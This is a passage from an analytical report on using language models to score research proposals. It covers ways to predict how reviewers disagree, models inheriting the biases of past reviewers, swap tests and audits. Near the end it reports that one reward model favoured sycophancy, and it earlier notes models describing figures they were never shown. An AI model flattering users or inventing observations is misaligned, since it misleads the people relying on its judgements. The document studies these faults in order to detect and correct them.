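A model can also predict how a group's verdicts will be distributed without predicting who will give which verdict. For a divisive proposal, it might give a 50% chance of a 9 and a 50% chance of a 3. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained models to do this by minimising

L = αD(p‖q) + (1 − α)C

where p is the distribution of the human verdicts on an item and q is the model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q fits p:

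D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

C is the usual fine-tuning loss for the most common verdict, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If three of four reviewers reject a proposal, p is 0.75 for "reject" and 0.25 for "accept". The divergence is 0.006 for a model that gives "reject" a probability of 0.70, and 0.60 for one that gives it 0.99. Both models favour the majority's verdict, but the second has a larger divergence because it gives "accept" a probability of only 0.01, although one in four reviewers chose it.

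Four reviewers give only a rough idea of what a larger group would think, so Chen and colleagues slightly altered p during training, each time in the direction that made the model's current prediction least accurate. This discourages the model from fitting the exact proportions in a small sample.

They tested the method on judgements about logical relations between sentences, news summaries and chatbot answers. It matched the distributions of human judgements more closely than GPT-4o or training on only the most common verdict did. These results may not carry over to expert panels. The summary data, for example, mixed experts' ratings with crowd workers', so some of the spread may have come from differences in expertise.

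Prompting is easier but less reliable. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small open models could predict how opinions were divided on whether messages were hateful or abusive. The models could do this to some extent from instructions alone, but adding labelled examples often did not make them cover the full range of opinions.

Another approach is to predict each person's verdict and combine the predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm, using labels from annotators who weren't specialists. Teams could predict individual verdicts, the overall spread of verdicts, or both. One entry, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), put ten of each annotator's past labels in the prompt and combined the predictions, which gave a competitive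 estimate of the spread.

A group of simulated individuals can look more united than the real group. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compares a simulated panel of chief financial officers with a real survey over 93 quarters. Average optimism was similar in the two panels, at 58.6 and 60.8, but the standard deviation was 12.3 for the simulated answers and 16.5 for the real ones. A funder relying on a simulated panel of reviewers with this flaw would underestimate how often another set of reviewers would reverse a decision.

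### One expert, a pooled standard or a spread

Suppose half of the panel gives a proposal 9 and the other half gives it 3. The three targets then require different records and give different answers:

| Target | Past reviews needed | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | Many by that expert | 9 or 3, depending on the expert |
| Pooled standard | Any, by any member | 6 |
| Spread of opinions | Several for each proposal | Equal chances of 9 and 3 |

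The most that a model of one expert could gain over a pooled standard depends on how stable that expert's opinions are. In the earlier example where single reviews correlated at 0.25, the variance of the shared opinion, F, was 1 and the variance of the reviewer's own opinion, E, was 3. Let S be the part of E that would stay the same if the reviewer scored the proposals again. A perfect pooled model correlates at 0.5 with the reviewer's scores, and a perfect model of that reviewer correlates at

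√((F + S) / (F + E))

If S is 0, this is also 0.5, and modelling the individual gains nothing. If S is 1.5, it rises to √(2.5 / 4) = 0.79. The fraction under the root is also the correlation between the reviewer's scores on two occasions. Before building any individual models, a panel can therefore estimate the possible gain by asking members to rescore some old proposals. A real model trained on 20 reviews would achieve only part of that gain.

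*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI-written medical answers met particular criteria. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation, so a model would gain little from knowing how strict each physician was. The criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% could include both random error and stable differences in how physicians judge particular cases. The data can't separate the two because they contain only one verdict per physician on each answer and criterion.

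Predicting the spread would also be difficult with these physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but Borgohain and Mariathas could hardly predict which ones. A model using features such as the length of the answer had an AUC of only 0.58, and models using embeddings of the full text scored slightly below chance. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the patient's question raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. When a question is incomplete or ambiguous, asking for the missing information may help more than modelling the physicians' differences.

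## Tests for biases inherited from past reviewers

A model that learns a panel's standard from past reviews will also learn any prejudice in them, and measuring its agreement with the panel won't reveal this. Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, submit equally good proposals. Fair scores in each group would have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The panel has always scored group B's proposals half a point too low, perhaps without noticing, and it funds every proposal that scores at least 6.5. It funds 31% of group A's proposals and 16% of group B's.

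One model copies the panel perfectly, while another gives every proposal its fair score. If the groups are the same size, the two models compare with the panel's record as follows:

| | Copying model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on group A | 0 | 0 |
| Average error on group B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Funding decisions that match the panel's | 100% | 92.5% |
| Correlation with the panel's scores | 1 | 0.97 |
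| Share of group B's proposals funded | 16% | 31% |

The copying model scores higher than the fair model on every measure of agreement, but with realistic noise the two become hard to tell apart. If reviewers' scores correlate at 0.25 within each group, the copying model correlates at 0.51 with a single reviewer and the fair model at 0.50. A funder would hardly notice that difference, even though the copying model halves group B's chances.

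### Bias in the record

A low average score for one group could mean that its proposals were weaker, so the clearest evidence of bias comes from randomised experiments. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes one at WSDM, a computer-science conference, where two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two could not. Seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 60% for papers by famous authors or from top universities, and roughly doubled them for papers from top companies.

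The evidence of bias over language is more limited. In their study of writing style, Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) in which reviewers gave the same research lower ratings when its English seemed non-native. The experiment covered only abstracts, and its results were preliminary. The journal *Stroke* also gave lower priority to submissions from non-English-speaking countries and accepted fewer of them. This pattern remained after researchers adjusted for other differences, though they may have missed some.

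Reviewers can also be biased about the language a paper studies. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) looks at reviews in language technology, where a reviewer may complain that researchers tested a method only on a language other than English. The complaint is fair if the paper claims that its method works for languages in general, and biased if the paper set out to study one language. A funder checking its past reviews for this bias would therefore need the proposals too.

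*Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of a language-model reviewer, cites earlier evidence that signs of an author's gender and race can affect human reviewers too, and adds that such biases can be stronger when the work is interdisciplinary or unconventional. Direct evidence that reviewers dislike novelty is harder to find. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) list papers that ICLR rejected and other researchers later cited heavily. One of them introduced MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text. Reviewers gave it an average score of 5.25, and it has since received 1,618 citations. Such cases show that reviewers miss influential papers, but novelty may not have been the reason.

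### Biases that a model already has

A model can favour famous universities without learning to do so from a panel's reviews, because its original training data contain plenty of text about them. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models for this bias using 252 ICLR 2025 papers. They attached one invented author to each paper and changed only the author's details. For the prestige test, they used eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities.

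They recorded the model's final rating and its expected rating, which is the average of all possible ratings weighted by the model's probability for each. Suppose the model gives a 6 an 80% probability and a 7 a 20% probability. Its final rating is 6 and its expected rating is 6.2. If seeing a famous university's name changes the probabilities to 70% and 30%, the final rating is still 6, but the expected rating rises to 6.3. The table shows how often each kind of university led to the higher rating on papers that ICLR had accepted. The remaining comparisons were ties.

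| Model | Final rating: higher-ranked | Final rating: lower-ranked | Expected rating: higher-ranked | Expected rating: lower-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.6% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 56.8% | 27.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | not measured | not measured |

Expected ratings show a preference that is mostly invisible in final ratings, but even a 0.01-point difference in expected rating counts as a win, so the preference may be tiny. Its effect on decisions was modest for QwQ, which accepted 21.4% of ICLR's rejected papers when the author came from a highly ranked university and 17.5% otherwise. Authors with 100 publications at top venues also did better than those with none, and senior researchers did better than undergraduates. The effects of gender were small and varied in direction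 between models.

These were mostly small models from 2024 and 2025. A later audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), found that the author's identity had minimal effect. The models it tested had more basic faults. They gave inflated scores, missed errors and described figures they had not been shown.

A model's own biases can also be the opposite of human ones. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models on hiring decisions. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones, and the training that makes models helpful and safe changed the size of these effects. If a funder's model favours one group after learning from past reviews, the bias may not come from those reviews. The funder would have to run the same test with and without the reviews, which none of these audits did, and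 count only the difference as inherited bias.

### Confident writing and machine-written papers

Removing authors' names doesn't remove their writing style. In their October 2026 study of confident and cautious versions of 504 ICLR papers, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also measured how closely the models' scores for the original papers agreed with the human reviewers'. Human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.835 on the same measure.

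| Model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% | 0.791 |

Claude agreed with human reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with one another, but it also had the strongest preference for confident language of the three models. A funder that chose the model that agreed most with reviewers would have picked the one most affected by wording.

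The agreement measure is also easy to do well on. It is 1 minus the average distance between a judge's score and the average of the other human reviewers' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human reviewers were 0.165 away from the rest on average, for an agreement of 0.835. Suppose single reviews correlate at about 0.33, as they did at ICLR 2025, and each average covers three reviews. A judge that gave every paper the same middling score would then be about 0.13 away, for an agreement of 0.87. A judge that perfectly predicted the reviewers' shared opinion would reach only about 0.92.

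Wording affected scores mainly because the models gave cautious papers lower scores. Claude gave the original papers an average of 4.68, the confident versions 4.58 and the cautious versions 4.17. Adding hedges such as "may" and "suggests" to the confident versions lowered their scores from all three models, while removing emphatic words such as "clearly" significantly changed only Claude's scores. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so few real papers would lose this much. A reader might also reasonably take a hedge on every claim as a sign that the evidence was weak.

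No human reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so we can't tell whether the models picked up this preference from people. The study gives firmer evidence that native-sounding English has little effect on the models' judgements. To check that the test could have detected a larger effect, the researchers told the models to give weight to linguistic style. Claude then preferred the native-sounding version 44% of the time and the other version 10% of the time. Without that instruction, it had shown no clear preference on the same papers.

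Models may also favour papers that other models wrote. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), Li, Gu and colleagues used a system built on DeepSeek models to write papers from the keywords of 100 human-written ICLR papers. A DeepSeek reviewer then scored both sets. In comparisons between papers with the same keywords, the machine-written paper won 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%. Human evaluators did not share this preference. The reviewer also repeatedly gave low scores to some human-written papers that discussed matters such as risk and fairness, which the human evaluators considered valuable.

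Li and colleagues attribute the preference to writing style, but the reviewer may also have been responding to the results in the machine-written papers. To save time, the system predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and invented results can be tidier than real ones. A funder would have reason to worry about either explanation.

### Experiments that add a known bias

The most direct test would add a known bias to past reviews, give them to a model, and measure how much of the bias the model reproduces. Few experiments have done this. Those described here used university applications, job recommendations or census records, so none tested a language-model judge on reviews of research.

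In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) came closest to testing whether models inherit past reviewers' biases. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points each, and trained simple statistical models on the altered scores. The models used embeddings of the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts, without a separate input for gender.

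To measure the resulting bias, the researchers made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and other clues. The bias is the average difference between a model's scores for the two versions, and it follows this formula:

bias = bias without the alteration + 2b × d

Here d is how much the change of version raises the model's estimated probability that the applicant is a man. It was 0.91, because the embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly. With b at 1, men gained two points on women in the record, and the formula predicts a shift in the model's bias of about 1.8 points towards men. The measured biases matched the formula closely. When b reached 2.5, a policy of admitting the top fifth by predicted score admitted almost no women, and the true scores of those admitted fell.

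The models trained on the unaltered scores favoured women by 0.67 points, even though the admissions officers' scores showed no sign of this bias. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings left out some information that mattered to the officers and was related to gender, so the models used gender as a substitute. A biased model therefore doesn't prove that the past reviewers were biased.

They also tried replacing the embeddings with 396 measures that the admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model extracted these from the applications. The resulting models showed almost no bias at any level of b. They matched the altered scores less well than the embedding models did, but matched the original scores better. This is the same reversal as in the two-group example, and the researchers could detect it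 only because they knew the original scores.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, ran a similar test on language models. They started with 400 preferences about which of two jobs to recommend to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They changed a growing share of the preferences to fit gender stereotypes, then trained several reward models on the resulting data. Reward models score responses so that another model can learn from the best ones. The more biased the preferences were, the more often the final language model made stereotyped recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which the preferences hadn't covered.

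A reward model built from written criteria passed on much less of the bias. One reason is that its criteria could record whether a person's gender affected a response, but not which gender benefited. The comparison also favoured this model because it learned from only 200 of the job preferences, mixed with three times as many unaltered rankings on other subjects, while the other reward models trained on all 400 job preferences and nothing else.

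Experiments with examples in the prompt are older and used tables of personal data. *DecodingTrust* (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict people's incomes from census records, and found that more unbalanced examples produced more biased predictions. *DemoShapley* (2024) varied the imbalance in the examples while keeping the test records balanced, and bias generally rose with the imbalance. Models are trained on much more information about research than about rows in a table, so examples may influence them less when they judge proposals. A funder could test this by lowering the past scores of some randomly chosen proposals that share a harmless feature, such as a particular font, and checking whether the model gives lower scores to new proposals with that feature.

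### Missing outcomes and AI-written reviews

Even an unbiased panel leaves better evidence about the work it accepted than about the work it rejected. A funder can see how its funded projects turned out, but most rejected projects never happen, so it can't tell which of those rejections were mistakes. Rejected papers are easier to trace because authors can publish them elsewhere, but Rasool and colleagues could match only 2,365 of 10,253 to a later publication. The rest may have been worse, or their authors may have changed the titles or given up. A model trained on the matched papers therefore learns from authors who persisted, and these may come disproportionately from well-funded groups.

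Other language models may also have written some of the past reviews, partly or wholly. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in November 2025 that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Such estimates depend on the detector's error rate. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews were AI-assisted. Scores in those reviews were about 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers.

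If a fifth of the reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher, the average would rise by only 0.03. The larger risk is a change in which qualities earn a paper a high score. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's reviews with human reviews of 1,441 papers. The human reviewers emphasised the novelty of a study's design and the clarity of its presentation more, while GPT-5-mini focused more on empirical rigour and technical details. A judge trained on a mixture of human and GPT-5-mini reviews would probably give novelty less weight than human reviewers do.

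AI-written reviews in the test set also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge matches 40% of human verdicts and 80% of verdicts from a similar model. If a fifth of the held-out reviews are AI-written, its measured agreement will be 48%. A funder can avoid this by testing only on reviews written before language models were widely used, but those reflect an older standard. It could also pay a few experts to write new reviews under supervision, which would cost more and produce a smaller test set.

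### Hiding identities and balancing examples

Hiding names is easy, and the WSDM experiment suggests that it prevents some bias in new human reviews. It helps less when a model is trained on past reviews, because their scores already include the bias. Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender from applications, but a model could still classify applicants as men or women with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.996 before. A model trained on the edited applications can therefore still penalise women based on the remaining clues. Hiding names also removes information that a funder may legitimately want, such as whether the team has done this kind of work before.

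There is some evidence that balancing the examples in a prompt reduces bias. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5's predictions of high income initially differed between groups by 0.46. As the number of balanced examples rose, the difference fell to 0.25 and then 0.19, but accuracy also fell, from 73.0% to 67.5% and then 63.5%. *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) reversed the labels on the examples, which narrowed the gaps between groups further but greatly reduced accuracy.

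For a funding panel, balancing the prompt between groups may not fix the main problem. In the two-group example, a group B proposal that the panel scored at 6.5 deserved a 7. A prompt with equal numbers of funded proposals from each group would still show the model that group B proposals have to be better to get the same score. Adding half a point to group B's past scores would correct this, but the funder would have to know the size of the bias to do so.

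Written criteria, like the 396 measures in the admissions study, address the problem more directly because they leave the model less room to use irrelevant clues. Developing those measures took the researchers and admissions staff a good deal of work, including sitting in on committee discussions. The weights given to criteria can also be biased. If women do more public service and the past scores penalised women, a model may learn to give public service too little weight. A quality that nobody thought to list also earns no credit, which is a particular drawback for unusual research.

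### Swap tests

A swap test changes one detail that shouldn't matter, such as a name, a university or the tone of the writing, and compares the model's scores. It needs no correct answers, so a funder can run it on any set of past proposals. It mainly requires extra model runs and care to change only one thing.

The number of proposals needed depends on how consistent the model is. In the study of confident wording, repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores is √2 times as large. With 200 proposals, one run per version and a similar effect on each proposal, the standard error would be about 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. The funder could then detect an average bias of about 0.1 points in Claude and 0.25 points in Gemini. Running each version several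 times would allow it to detect smaller biases.

Passing a swap test doesn't prove that a model is fair. Isley and colleagues show mathematically that a model always passes if the swapped details are removed from the material it works from, but it can still use other clues to gender. They also tested averaging a model's scores for the male and female versions of each application, which always passes too. This method admitted fewer women and a weaker class than the model with written criteria, because it cancelled an advantage for women that had made up for missing information about their applications.

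*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that, in a hiring task, the internal signals that affected models' decisions differed between demographic groups even when the decisions did not. Tests of behaviour alone may therefore miss differences that could affect decisions in harder cases. Comparing expected ratings as well as final ones, as in the test of universities, would catch some of these differences, but this is only possible with models whose probabilities are available.

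### Checking against later outcomes

If the panel held group B to a higher standard, the group B projects it funded should turn out better than the group A projects. In the two-group example, the average true quality of funded proposals is 7.1 for group A and 7.5 for group B. A funder could look for this gap without knowing anything about the rejected proposals. Comparing averages can mislead if quality varies more in one group than in the other, so comparing proposals that only just passed is safer. Their true quality would be about 6.5 for group A and 7 for group B.

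The test also needs a measure of success that doesn't share the panel's bias. Citations are a poor choice for detecting favouritism towards famous universities, because they partly reflect prestige.

Rasool and colleagues went further and trained a model on later outcomes. They first fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on conference reviews. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using this reward:

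R = 10 − 1.8 |r − c/5| + bonus

Here r is the model's rating and c is the paper's citation count, with c/5 capped at 10. The bonus is 4 points if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rated it at least 7. The table shows results for the 1,000 most cited papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. The last column gives the share of high-impact papers rated at least 7.

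| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with citations | High-impact papers rated at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.11 | 0.492 | 1.8% |
| Model trained on reviews | 5.57 | 0.681 | 4.7% |
| ReviewGuard | 6.08 | 0.776 | 10.2% |

ReviewGuard scored these papers almost a point higher than the human reviewers did, so it would have given more of them a 7 or higher even if it had been no better at ranking them. The published results don't show how many unimportant papers it would also have scored that high. It still missed about nine-tenths of the high-impact ones.

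Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The human ratings averaged 5.32 for the most cited tenth of papers and 5.06 for the least cited tenth, with no steady trend in between, which doesn't fit a rank correlation of 0.492. High-impact papers were supposedly the top 12% of the 2,365 rejected papers, so about 284 papers should have at least 120 citations each, but the second hundred in the ranking averaged only 47. The underlying model also dates from 2024, so its original training data could have included later discussion of well-known papers such as the one on MMBench.

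Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that citations vary between fields and reflect bias and self-citation, and that their reward doesn't correct for field. They also didn't test whether ReviewGuard treats different groups of authors more fairly than reviewers do. Their results support using such a model to suggest rejected papers for a second look, but aren't evidence that training on outcomes removes inherited bias.

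### Auditing a model and auditing a panel

Defenders of language-model judges can reply that human panels are biased too, and that a model's bias is easier to find. The WSDM experiment needed hundreds of reviewers because someone who has already read a paper can't judge it afresh under a different author's name. A model can score the same proposal under 50 applicants' names in an afternoon. A funder that found a half-point penalty for certain names could also correct the model's scores at once, whereas telling panel members about their bias may not change how they score.

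The reply is strongest for models with explicit criteria. Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to one model's preferences and found a positive weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), even though the written principles meant to guide those preferences discourage it. Because they could see the weight, they could replace it with a penalty, and the retrained model's ratings then depended much less on whether users had said they liked a piece of writing. In a fine-tuned model without explicit criteria, they would have had to suspect sycophancy first and design a test for it.

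Swap tests also find only the biases that somebody thinks to look for. A funder might test names and universities for years without testing whether hedged writing affects judgements. A panel has some protection against an undetected bias because its members have different prejudices, whereas a single model applies the same bias to every proposal. A funder that replaces its panel with a model therefore needs to test the model more thoroughly than it tested its reviewers.
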